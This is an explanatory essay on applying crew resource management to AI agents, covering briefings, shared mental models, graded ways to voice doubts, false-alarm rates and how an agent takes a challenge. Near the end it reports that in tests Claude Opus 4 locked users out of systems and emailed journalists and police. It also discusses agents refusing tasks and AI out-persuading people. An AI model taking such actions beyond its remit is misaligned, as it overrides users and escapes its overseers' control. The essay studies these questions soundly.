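*Crew Resource Management for AI Pairing* (Schwab, 2026) applies crew resource management to AI agents that write and edit software. The developer first states the phase of the work, such as investigation or execution, and who is doing what. Usually the agent drafts and the developer decides. Before editing any file, the agent restates the planned change in its own words. It then makes one limited change and reports which files it edited, what it assumed and how it checked the result.

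In Schwab's example of what the repetition can catch, a developer asks for new login software on only the administrators' part of a service, and the agent's reply describes a change to the whole service. The developer should reject the reply and ask exactly which parts the agent will change.

*The AI Pilot in Command*, an article by an airline pilot, focuses more on how much to delegate. It borrows four levels of autonomy from the Human-AI Integration Framework. At the lowest level, the AI only assists. At the next, it produces complete work and a person reviews all of it. At the two highest, the agent works alone while the person samples its output or handles exceptions. An agent moves up only after repeated success and moves down as soon as it starts to fail. The pilot treats an agent's standing instructions as working agreements and wants it to wait for acknowledgement before doing anything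 destructive. The pilot also recommends that people do some of the work without AI, so that they can still judge what it produces.

Neither author reports a test. Schwab argues that the cockpit "already did the experimentation", but aviation's experience with readbacks comes from people, who usually repeat an instruction wrongly if they misheard it. An AI agent may repeat an instruction perfectly and still edit a file it should have left alone. The list of changed files is a better check, as long as it comes from the software that tracks changes, not from the agent.

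The rule about waiting has a similar weakness. Bhattacharyya and colleagues could verify that their copilot would respect a pilot's refusal. A developer who writes the same rule into a language model's instructions has no proof that the model will follow it, and would do better to block destructive actions until a person approves them.

### What the comparisons can support

CRM-A is an argument, and Matessa's measure is a way to analyse designs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a working copilot but checked it only against its own requirements. The best evidence comes from NASA, which compared its planner with and without teaming features. Even there, the measured benefits were mostly in operators' preference and confidence, and operators worked more slowly with the features.

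NASA's comparison also cannot isolate the effect of CRM. It tested the teaming features together, so any benefit might have come from the table, the sliders or the checklist alone. A clear table of hospital distances would help an operator whether or not its design drew on CRM.

A better test would give every operator the same planner and the same table, but let only half of them correct the planner's facts. The researchers would make some of the planner's recommendations wrong, as in the Cheyenne example, and count how many bad diversions each group accepted. The result would show whether two-way communication improves decisions or only makes operators feel better about them.

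## Briefings and shared mental models with an AI

NASA's planner would have kept recommending Cheyenne because it had no record of what the pilot knew about the hospital there. Two pilots would share that kind of knowledge in a briefing. Psychologists call the result a shared mental model, which means that team members have a matching understanding of the task and of what each member knows, can do and will do.

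The task part of a shared mental model covers goals, procedures, equipment, constraints and likely actions. The teammate part covers roles, habits, skills and expertise. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that models can match without being identical. A drone's photographer need not know how to fly it, but she must know that the pilot needs her altitude limits before the drone reaches the target. Two members' models match if they would give compatible answers to a question such as "Who will do what if the target moves?"

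A shared mental model is different from situation awareness, transparency and trust, though people often confuse them, and Asiana Flight 214 illustrates the differences. A mental model is lasting knowledge, such as how the autothrottle behaves in HOLD. Situation awareness is knowledge of the present moment. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), at the US Army Research Laboratory, define it as noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The pilot flying had a wrong mental model, because he thought the autothrottle would "wake up", and he lost situation awareness, because he did not notice the speed falling. Transparency is how much a machine shows of what it is doing and why, and the HOLD label provided a little of it. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the machine, and the pilot relied on the autothrottle for something it could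 not do.

### What an AI's half can consist of

A matching mental model is harder to define for a machine. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research say that an agent "understands" the work only in a practical sense, by which they mean the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. They make no claim about human-like comprehension. An AI agent's representations might include a file of goals and roles, the messages in its current session, and whatever it absorbed in training. A colleague can read the file but can't read what the agent absorbed in training, so the better test is whether the agent's actions fit with everyone else's.

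By that test, most AI systems model the task better than they model their teammates. Lindley and colleagues note that research on explaining AI is often one-sided, because the person learns about the AI while the AI keeps no model of the person. An agent that processes invoices may have every payment rule on file but no record of which manager knows the suppliers.

### A worked briefing

A crew briefing sets out the plan, the threats, the roles and when to speak up. Shively and colleagues note that it also lets the members assess each other and adapt to each other's style. The army uses two checks of understanding that airlines' short read-backs don't provide. In a confirmation briefing, as Madison and colleagues describe it, subordinates restate the mission, the commander's intent and their own tasks. In a back-brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out those tasks, including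 the risks and the resources they need, so the commander can check how they plan to act on the order as well as whether they received it.

Suppose a dispatcher is briefing an AI agent about a flight due in Denver at 8 p.m., when forecasters expect thunderstorms. She wants it to rank Colorado Springs, Pueblo and Cheyenne as alternates. She names two threats: the storms may drift south over Colorado Springs, and Cheyenne has no ground staff after 9 p.m. The agent will collect the weather data and calculate the fuel, but only she will choose an airport and send the route to the crew. The agent must alert her at once if the aircraft would reach any alternate with less than an hour's fuel, or if two weather sources disagree.

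She then asks the agent to explain its plan in its own words. It replies that it will rank Colorado Springs and Pueblo, leave out Cheyenne because there is no ground staff, and report any fuel figure below an hour. The reply is fluent but has two mistakes. It wrongly rules out Cheyenne, since a flight that diverted at eight would arrive at about half past, while the staff were still there. It also omits the instruction about conflicting weather. If the agent had repeated her instructions word for word, she would have missed the mistake about Cheyenne. She corrects both points and has the agent explain them again.

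Finally, she tries a case the briefing did not cover. The flight is still circling at 8:40 when a storm closes Colorado Springs. The agent should now put Pueblo first, since the aircraft would reach Cheyenne after the staff had left, and it should tell her so without sending the route. If it gets this right, she has some evidence that it can apply the briefing and not only repeat it. The airline should still block the agent from sending routes, because she has ruled that out, just as it should block a coding agent from actions that have been ruled out.

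The agent should ask questions of its own, which language models tend not to do. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which the models produced fewer clarifications and acknowledgements than people and responded as if both sides already understood each other. Lindley and colleagues also observed a small team of scientists who addressed this by having their agent ask structured questions, one at a time, before any analysis. The scientists often gathered round the screen to agree on the answers. Three of them gave different answers to one question, so briefing the agent revealed a disagreement within the team.

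### The synthetic pilot

The synthetic teammate that failed to anticipate what its drone crew needed to know was the pilot. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the simulated task, which is to photograph targets on the ground. For each target, the navigator tells the pilot about the next waypoint and its restrictions. The pilot and the photographer then agree on a height and speed that suit the camera, and the photographer reports when she has a good picture. Each member has information that the others need, and they communicate only by text.

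The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the synthetic pilot from about 2,400 if-then rules and a 58,000-word vocabulary, using software that imitates human memory and attention. The main experiment had thirty teams. In ten, the synthetic pilot flew with two people. Ten control teams had a novice human pilot, and in the other ten the pilot was an experimenter who followed a script for asking for and passing on information at the right time. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

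| | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) found no statistically significant difference in team score between the synthetic and novice teams. They therefore conclude that the synthetic teams did as well as all-human ones on whole missions but handled individual targets less efficiently. The novice pilots improved with practice, while the synthetic pilot's score fell. The synthetic pilot had averaged 889 in earlier tests with simple software partners, more than the novices scored, so it could evidently fly, but it did much worse with human partners.

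Cooke and colleagues attribute the inefficiency to how team members share information. Members of good teams increasingly "push" information, telling a colleague what she needs before she asks, while members of weaker teams "pull" it by asking. A message log in Cooke (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, gives an example of pulling. The synthetic pilot asks for the next waypoint and gets the answer 56 seconds later. Forty seconds after that, it asks for the following waypoint and waits more than two minutes for the answer.

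The counts only partly support that explanation. The synthetic teams gave the fewest status updates and had to repeat requests most often, but they also asked about each other's status less than the novice teams did (5.5 times against 14.2 in the first mission, and 5.8 against 7.4 in the last). The novice teams' questions fell by almost half as they learned what their colleagues would need, while the synthetic teams' questions hardly changed. That lack of change is the stronger sign that the synthetic teams were not forming a shared mental model.

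The set-up may explain some of this. The pilot had trouble with ordinary English, so its human teammates had to write to it from a template, which could have discouraged them from volunteering information. In four missions it stopped interacting with them, and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. A current language model would understand the messages far better, but it would not necessarily know when a colleague needs one.

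In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory studied what people expect of a machine before it has done anything. Twenty teams flew with a human pilot out of sight, and the researchers told half of them that the pilot was a computer. Both groups scored about the same, but those told it was a computer rated the pilot more highly as a teammate. Afterwards, 90% of that group said they had at some point suspected the pilot was a person, though the question was leading.

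Cooke's team also tested how people respond when such a teammate fails. An experimenter pretended to be the synthetic pilot for just over 20 teams and failed on purpose. The teams overcame 65% of display failures and 64% of failures in which the pilot misunderstood a message, but only 41% of simulated attacks, in which the drone entered the wrong area while the pilot sent reassuring reports. With practice, the teams got better at handling display failures but worse at handling the pilot's misunderstandings, which suggests that working with a machine does not by itself teach people how it fails.

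These experiments also raise a doubt about shared mental models. In the earlier experiment, the researchers measured them by having each person rate how closely pairs of terms such as "altitude" and "zoom" were related, then comparing the patterns of ratings within each team. The teams' performance scores rose over five missions, but teammates' patterns grew no more alike. Cooke argues from results like this that teamwork consists more of interaction between members than of shared knowledge. However, other researchers have repeatedly linked shared knowledge to better performance, and rating word pairs is a crude test of whether a navigator knows when her pilot needs a waypoint. Still, the result is a good reason to spend less of a briefing on facts and more on who will tell whom what, and when.

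### Reading about a teammate or practising with it

The synthetic pilot's partners learned about it mostly by working with it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared that approach with written instruction. Sixty people played a surveillance game in which a participant and an AI agent each flew an aircraft and identified targets as hostile or neutral. Either could fly closer to a hostile target to identify its weapons, but doing so risked damage. The agent's aircraft withstood damage better. Twenty participants read a six-page model card, a document that explains how an AI system works and where it is weak. Another 20 flew a practice round with the agent. The last 20 learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then flew four rounds of four minutes.

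Average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 for people who read the card, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for those who did neither. But those who had read the card or practised were quicker to send the tougher aircraft after the weapons, a tactic the others began to adopt in later rounds. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent choose its own priorities, while card readers gave it more direct orders. Eight card readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read.

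The card also encouraged caution. What it said about the agent was true, but its readers based too simple a plan on it. Many gave the agent all the dangerous work and finished with about 1,300 points: 600 for finding the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. To score more, they would have had to take on some of the weapons themselves and finish early, because the agent could not identify them all in time. Many players who tried this lost more points than they gained, though the best players benefited.

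None of the groups could predict the agent well. On a three-question quiz about what it would do, card readers averaged 1.85, those who had practised 1.84 and the rest 1.50. These differences could be due to chance. One question asked whether the agent would head for a single target or a cluster, and 60% of the card readers answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In interviews, participants said they most wanted to know how the agent chose its targets and what it did better or worse than they did. Most found its exact formulas too complex to use during the game.

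Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and time to explore, although they did not test the combination. Their agent followed fixed rules that a card could describe in full. Practice is more important with a learned AI system, particularly on cases the system gets wrong, because no card can fully describe how it behaves.

A person also learns more about an AI's mistakes if she has looked at the situation herself. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked people to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Some saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle before they assessed the landing path and received the AI's advice; others started with the landing path. In one of two studies, each with 90 participants, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed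 under one undisclosed condition. The researchers report that people who saw the background first made better decisions and were better at working out where the AI failed.

### When an update moves the errors

Knowing where an AI fails is perhaps the most useful part of a person's model of it, but an update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues described how a new version can be more accurate than the old one and still make the team of person and AI perform worse.

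Suppose an AI agent processes 100 invoices a week, 80 domestic and 20 foreign. It gets all the domestic ones right but only half of the foreign ones, so its accuracy is 90%. The manager has learned this, so she checks only the foreign invoices and corrects the ten errors, and the firm pays every invoice correctly. An update then raises the agent's accuracy to 95%, but it now gets 76 of the domestic invoices and 19 of the foreign ones right. The manager still checks only the foreign invoices, so she corrects one error and misses four, and the firm goes from making no wrong payments to making four a week.

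Even if she is told about the update, she would have to check all 100 invoices to catch the five that are wrong, because the errors are now spread evenly. The old version made twice as many mistakes, but she could find them all by checking a fifth of the invoices. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement of five percentage points. Bansal and colleagues therefore wanted developers to also consider how often an update fails on cases that the old version got right.

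More recent work raises the same concern about systems that change without a formal release. Madison and colleagues warn that an accurate shared mental model is harder to maintain when an AI changes its behaviour through learning, and they want displays to tell users about changes in its capabilities and possible biases. Lindley and colleagues add that a written description of what an agent can do may go out of date. An organisation should therefore give a new briefing with each update. The invoice manager needs to know which kinds of invoice the agent now gets wrong, and until she does, she should check a sample of the ones she used to pass unread. There is little evidence on how quickly people adjust, partly because researchers seldom follow such teams for long. Wang and colleagues found long-term team development underexplored in the studies they reviewed.

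### What an agent loses between sessions

An AI agent can also lose its part of the shared mental model. When a session with a language model ends, the next one normally starts with only what the software has saved. The agent that planned Monday's diversions may have no record on Tuesday of the dispatcher's correction about Cheyenne. This resembles a handover between shifts, except that nobody can contact the earlier session afterwards to ask about what was missed.

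Saving everything a team produces does not ensure that its AI agents know its current goals. Lindley and colleagues studied two research teams and their own group, which kept its goals, plans and meeting transcripts (186 by the time of writing) in a shared store that both people and agents could read. The group developed its ideas in meetings and in sessions with agents but often did not update the goal files, which the agents consulted first. The agents could then faithfully follow an instruction that the team no longer meant. Lindley and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which giving agents files of background information made them more expensive to run without generally making them more successful.

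When one of the scientists passed an agent's code or analysis to a colleague, it usually showed what the agent had done but not why, and the record often left out the discussion that led to the decision. Lindley and colleagues draw on small groups, including their own, and nobody has yet tested the remedies they propose. The same failures are known from handovers between people.

A good handover note would include the reason for each instruction and when it expires. "Do not use Cheyenne after nine" could mislead an agent for months because it includes neither. From "Cheyenne has no ground staff after 9 p.m. until the new contract starts on 1 November", the agent in the next session can tell when to stop applying the rule, and a person can check whether it still makes sense. The note should also list unfinished work, options the dispatcher rejected and unchecked figures. The agent in the new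 session can then give a back-brief from the note before acting, as the agent did on Monday.

Going through all this at the start of every session would take more time than it saved. Lindley and colleagues suggest doing it only when an agent is about to act on information that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. A mistake in re-ranking airports is easy to correct, but the dispatcher should confirm that the note is still accurate before sending a route to a crew.

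The debriefing after a flight is the natural time to correct the note. The dispatcher can compare what she expected the agent to do with the log of what it did, which is safer than relying on the agent's own account of its reasons. If the agent ranked Cheyenne first at 9:15, she needs to find out whether the rule was missing from the note or the agent ignored it. If the rule was missing, she can add it. If the agent ignored it, a better note will not help, and she should check that kind of decision herself from then on.

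## How an AI should voice a doubt

In the Denver briefing, the dispatcher told the agent to alert her if two weather sources disagreed. She did not say how firmly it should do so, or what it should do if she failed to respond. CRM covers both points in detail, because junior pilots have often noticed a problem and mentioned it too weakly for the captain to act.

### From hint to command

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, studied how pilots correct each other. They gave 157 pilots from three US airlines descriptions of eight incidents and asked them to write exactly what they would say. In one incident, an aircraft is cruising in cloud at 31,000 feet, and the pilot flying is holding his course although the radar shows heavy rain 25 miles ahead. The table gives the researchers' examples of six ways to respond, from least to most direct, alongside equivalents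 for an AI agent whose user wants to delete an old test database but has selected the one that holds live customer orders.

| Form | Pilot approaching a storm | AI agent before a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "This database received an order two minutes ago." |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "It might be wise to check which database this is." |
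| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "Which database did you want to delete?" |
| Suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's look at the newest entries first." |
| Plain statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "We need to stop, because this database holds live orders." |
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Do not delete this." |

First officers mostly hinted, and captains mostly gave commands. When the risk was higher, first officers used plain statements for 16% of their requests instead of 4%, but they still hinted most often. Pilots in three European countries showed a similar but narrower split by rank.

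In a separate test, 63 pilots rated how well each form would get them to act while keeping a good atmosphere in the crew. Both ranks rated plain statements above commands, even when the risk was high. Adding a reason raised the ratings without making the request seem less direct. When the speaker was a first officer, captains also rated hints above commands, but a captain who reads a hint on paper has time to work out what it means. The captain of Flight 173 heard repeated hints about fuel while he was busy with the landing gear.

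A plain statement with a reason also suits an AI agent. Giving a reason matters more than being firm, because the user can check the reason. *Section 1*, teamwork guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), breaks an assertive statement into an opening, the concern, the problem, a proposed solution and an agreement on what to do next. The agent could write, "I haven't deleted this database yet because I'm concerned that it's the wrong one. It received 40 orders in the past hour, and the test copy received none. I can delete the test copy instead. Should I?"

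Sailors and hospital staff learn a scale called PACE, which starts with a probe, an alert and a challenge. The Nautical Institute's *The PACE model and assertiveness* gives the example of a chief officer who orders a sailor into an empty water tank. The third officer asks why nobody has tested the air (probe), then warns that the sailor may be unable to breathe (alert). When the chief officer says there is no time, the third officer says the crew should follow the procedure and test the air before anyone enters (challenge). The chief officer overrules him again, and the third officer says he will contact the ship's master.

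The Nautical Institute calls this last step "escalate", while *Twelve Tips for running in-situ simulation during a Coronavirus pandemic*, an article on training junior doctors, calls it "emergency action". Telling an AI agent to escalate sends the decision to someone with more authority, while telling it to take emergency action lets the agent decide. A first officer seconds from hitting the ground has nobody to call, but an agent about to delete something can usually wait for a person.

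### Warnings that crews must obey at once

Aircraft already have systems that warn crews when their flight path is dangerous. The terrain warning system sounds "pull up" if a crash is imminent. The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft to estimate how soon they will meet. It first sounds "traffic", which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it instructs them to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

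Pilots have to follow a command from TCAS, the collision avoidance system, within about five seconds, which leaves no time to discuss it. The other crew is also relying on them to follow it. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A pilot who does the opposite may steer into the other aircraft's path.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two positions alone, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone line. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through to him.

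The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew complied. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. TCAS did not send its commands to the ground, so the controller could not see the contradiction and repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

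German investigators blamed the late detection of the conflict and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS command. They also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators later stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller contradicts it. The copilot reported the command without adding "we need to climb", which puts the remark near the bottom of the scale. Nobody can know whether firmer words would have changed the captain's mind, but a clear rule would have made the argument unnecessary.

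An AI agent's doubts seldom deserve this kind of obedience. TCAS does one narrow, extensively tested job, and a crew that stops to verify its command may die, whereas a user about to delete a database can spend two minutes looking at the newest entries. A language model's error rate is also not known for every kind of doubt, and that information would be needed to justify a rule that people must defer to it.

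### How often an alarm is true

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose 1 deletion in 1,000 is a mistake, and an agent raises an alarm on 99% of the mistaken deletions and 1% of the correct ones. In 100,000 deletions, it raises alarms on 99 of the 100 mistakes and 999 of the 99,900 correct deletions. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are true.

Better detection hardly helps, because even an agent that caught every mistake would be right in only 9.1% of its alarms. To make half of them true, its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. The agent can also run a second test before it speaks. If that test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 91% of the cases that both tests flag are real mistakes.

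How the agent should speak depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Suppose restoring the live database would take two working days, or 960 minutes. At a 9% chance of a mistake, the expected loss is about 86 minutes, while a question takes the user perhaps two minutes to answer, so the agent should ask. Blocking the deletion until an administrator arrives an hour later would protect the data little better than a question that the user answers, and it would waste the hour in ten cases out of eleven. If the second check also fails, the agent has grounds to say plainly, "We need to stop."

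Suppose instead that the agent suspects a column has the wrong name, which would take five minutes to fix. At the same 9%, the expected loss is 27 seconds, less than the time lost to an interruption, so the agent can mention it in its final report. Shively and colleagues proposed a similar design for route changes, in which the machine suggests a change only if the benefit meets a minimum.

The calculation leaves out how each alarm affects people's response to the next. In experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. A user who has seen ten false alarms for every real one may dismiss a real one. An agent with a weak suspicion should therefore raise it in a way that does little damage if it is wrong, such as a question, and not say "we need to stop" until it has checked. Terrain warnings are an exception.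 Pilots should obey them even if many are false, because pulling up needlessly does far less harm than hitting a hill.

### Manner and expressed uncertainty

Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller's *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (2004) reported a small experiment that began much of the research on machine etiquette. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, did flight-like tasks in a simulator while an automated aid helped them diagnose engine faults. A polite version of the aid gave notice before offering advice and did not interrupt users who were already investigating, while an intrusive version interrupted users and rushed them. The aid was correct 80% of the time in some conditions and 60% in others.

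People diagnosed faults better with the polite aid at both levels of reliability. They did about as well with a polite aid that was right 60% of the time as with an intrusive one that was right 80% of the time. This supports waiting for a pause before raising a minor doubt. But politeness also raised people's trust, so a user may come to trust a courteous machine more than its record justifies.

A language model can also say how sure it is. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less and answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to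 chance.

Such phrases help only if they track how likely the model is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers to believe. For the deletion, "I think this may be the live database, but I've only checked its name" is more useful than "I might be wrong", because the user also learns what remains to be checked.

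Some researchers have given an AI the job of disagreeing. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave groups making decisions a recommendation from one AI model and had a language model play devil's advocate, arguing against either the recommendation or the group's majority. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the first AI only when they should. Soohwan Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups where a junior member disagreed with more senior ones. Participants found the discussion more flexible and were more satisfied with it, but groups can be more satisfied without making better decisions.

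A devil's advocate objects whether or not they have found a problem. That can help a group that agrees too quickly, but it is a poor model for how an agent should voice ordinary doubts. If an agent objected to every deletion, the user couldn't tell from its objections which one was wrong.

### A doubt can prevail without being right

The cockpit scales are based on the assumption that the hard part is getting a colleague to listen, but an AI may be too persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped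 choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The models were especially effective with people who already disagreed. In the first two studies combined, 48% of those who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

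The models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on the AI's methods. The restriction also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also poor judges of accuracy, as their sense that the other party had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of false claims.

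An agent that doubts a deletion differs from these persuaders. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, and the proposals had no correct answer to look up, whereas a user can check the agent's doubt by opening the database. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But an agent has to sway the user for only a minute to stop a deletion or bring one about.

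The findings therefore support a short challenge based on one fact that the user can verify. Fifteen supporting arguments would probably make the user more likely to give in, including in the ten cases out of eleven where the agent is wrong. Even a short challenge carries this risk, since the restricted model still matched expert debaters. The agent should also point to evidence it did not write, such as the database's log of recent orders.

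### After an ignored doubt

United Airlines' two-communication rule gives a crew a test for when speaking has failed. As quoted in Pope's *Order in the Cockpit* (1988), pilots should suspect that a colleague is partly incapacitated if he does not respond appropriately to two spoken communications, or to one if he has also departed significantly from a standard procedure or flight profile. Most flight managers added that the other pilot should take control if safety is about to be compromised. According to Flying's *The Human Factor*, about a quarter of copilots would otherwise let a captain continue a badly unstable approach when his incapacitation was not obvious.

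The rule is mainly for detecting a pilot who cannot respond, and Pope explains why it works badly when the pilot still can. A captain who has wandered off course may sneer "Of course!" when the first officer asks if he is all right. If the first officer then grabs the controls, the two may fight over them. Even a captain who was briefly incapacitated may recover, remember only that everything was normal, and refuse to let go. Some managers therefore softened the wording so that the other pilot "shall be prepared to" take command.

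The medical version of crew resource management handles disagreement better. According to AHRQ's *Tool*, a team member who sees a risk of serious harm should voice the concern at least twice, and the person challenged must acknowledge it. If the outcome is still unacceptable, the challenger goes to a supervisor and tells the whole team that he has done so.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to delete some data, and the agent warns him that it may include live orders. If he doesn't answer, the agent can wait, because delaying the deletion harms nobody, whereas an aircraft's landing approach continues even if nobody corrects it. If he writes "yes, go ahead", he may not have read the warning, so the agent should repeat it once, more plainly, and ask him to confirm that he wants to delete live orders. If he explains that his colleagues moved the live orders to a new server that morning, the agent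 should check this and then proceed. Raising the doubt a third time would only put pressure on a user who has understood and disagrees.

If the person asking an agent to delete a database insists without giving a reason, the agent can decline. He can still delete the database himself, so the refusal slows him down without blocking him. The agent had best decline before it starts, because stopping halfway may leave the data in a worse state than finishing or never starting.

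Telling a third party, such as the database administrator, protects customers who have no say in the conversation. It can also expose a user's private business over a false alarm. An organisation can reduce that risk by naming the third party in a working agreement that users have read, and by requiring the agent to tell the user before it contacts anyone.

Some actions keep the decision open. If the agent has permission to make backups, it could copy the database before deleting it, just as a first officer might ask for clearance around a storm while the captain is still deciding. Locking the user out is closer to seizing the controls. The user may have another way into the system and start undoing the agent's work before it has finished, which is the struggle Pope feared.

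Aircraft manufacturers are nevertheless adding systems that act when a crew does not. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper for the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, describes equipment that takes partial or full control if it assesses the crew's reaction as insufficient or unsuitable. According to the paper, controllers still know little about these functions, and current procedures do not fully address the effects on surrounding traffic. The controller at Überlingen also did not know what instruction the crew had received from a machine.

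### The developers' rules

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to flag a course of action that seems mistaken while respecting the final decision of the people they work for. A model that disagrees may raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. Anthropic says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

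OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats ordinary doubts similarly. If a user insists on a particular approach, the model should raise any major concerns and then comply, unless a higher-ranking rule forbids it. OpenAI also wants agents to limit side effects and prefer reversible actions. Under either document, the agent in the example should warn the user about the live orders before it touches them. Anthropic's document leaves the agent more room to refuse once the user has heard the concern.

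OpenAI and Anthropic both limit when their models may report concerns to outsiders. OpenAI does not want its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Anthropic allows Claude to report a concern through a channel approved by someone with the authority to approve it. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct without approval could be justified in principle, but asks Claude to rule it out for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

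The case for an AI taking more initiative is that a person in the same position would sometimes have a duty to act. A nurse who sees a colleague about to give a lethal dose should do more than voice a doubt, and AHRQ's guidance allows any team member to "stop the line" for an essential safety breach. If AI agents take over employees' work and only ever decline tasks, an organisation may lose people who would have reported a fraud.

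One argument against having AI agents report suspected wrongdoing is that most of their reports could be wrong. Suppose agents handle 10 million tasks a day, and 1 in 100,000 involves serious wrongdoing. If they detect 99% of those cases and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the other tasks, they would make 99 justified reports a day and about 10,000 unjustified ones. An agent also sees only part of the situation, and someone could plant documents to make it accuse an innocent person. A human employee who suspects fraud can spend a week asking questions before deciding whether to report it, but an agent may not be able to.

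Anthropic's tests showed how an agent might overreach. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes giving the model fictional evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a computer's command line and an instruction to take initiative. The model often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police.

These objections are much weaker for a report made inside the organisation. A database administrator can check the log and dismiss a mistaken alert in a minute, and nobody has been publicly accused. An organisation that wants its agents to do more than decline could therefore start by giving them an internal contact to alert, and count how many alerts turn out to be true before allowing the agents to take stronger action.

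## How an AI should take a challenge

When an AI agent thinks a database is live and a user insists on deleting it, the user may be right. An agent that voices doubts must therefore be able to drop them. It must also be able to admit a mistake in its own work when somebody points one out.

The NOTECHS markers for grading pilots cover responses to a challenge under conflict solving. A good crew member "concentrates on what is right rather than who is right", according to *GM6 ORO.FC.115 Crew resource management (CRM) training*, guidance from the CAA, the British aviation regulator. If a first officer tells the captain that he has set the wrong altitude, the captain should check the clearance rather than dismiss her because she is junior or change the altitude just because she sounds sure.

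In *Go-Around Callout and Immediate Response* (2010), the European regulator EASA backed a US recommendation that either pilot may call for a go-around, and that the crew must then abandon the landing immediately. The pilot flying does not first decide whether the call is right. A needless go-around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, and the crew can argue about it afterwards.

### "You are wrong" and "stop"

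When a person tells an AI system "You are wrong," the system should weigh that claim against its own evidence. If the person orders it to stop, it should obey whether or not it agrees.

Suppose an agent is ranking alternate airports and the dispatcher writes, "That fuel figure is wrong." The agent should recalculate. If it gets the same result, it should say so and show her the winds and weights it used. If she writes "Stop" while the agent is sending messages to crews, it should stop sending them, even if every message is correct. It can explain its disagreement afterward.

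An agent that treats every objection as an order will replace a correct fuel figure because the dispatcher doubted it, and she will lose the independent calculation she wanted. But if the agent treats "stop" as a claim to evaluate, it will resist correction most strongly when its judgement is faulty, because it uses the same judgement to assess the order. MCAS behaved like this on the 737 MAX, resuming its nose-down trim after each interruption because the false sensor reading had not changed.

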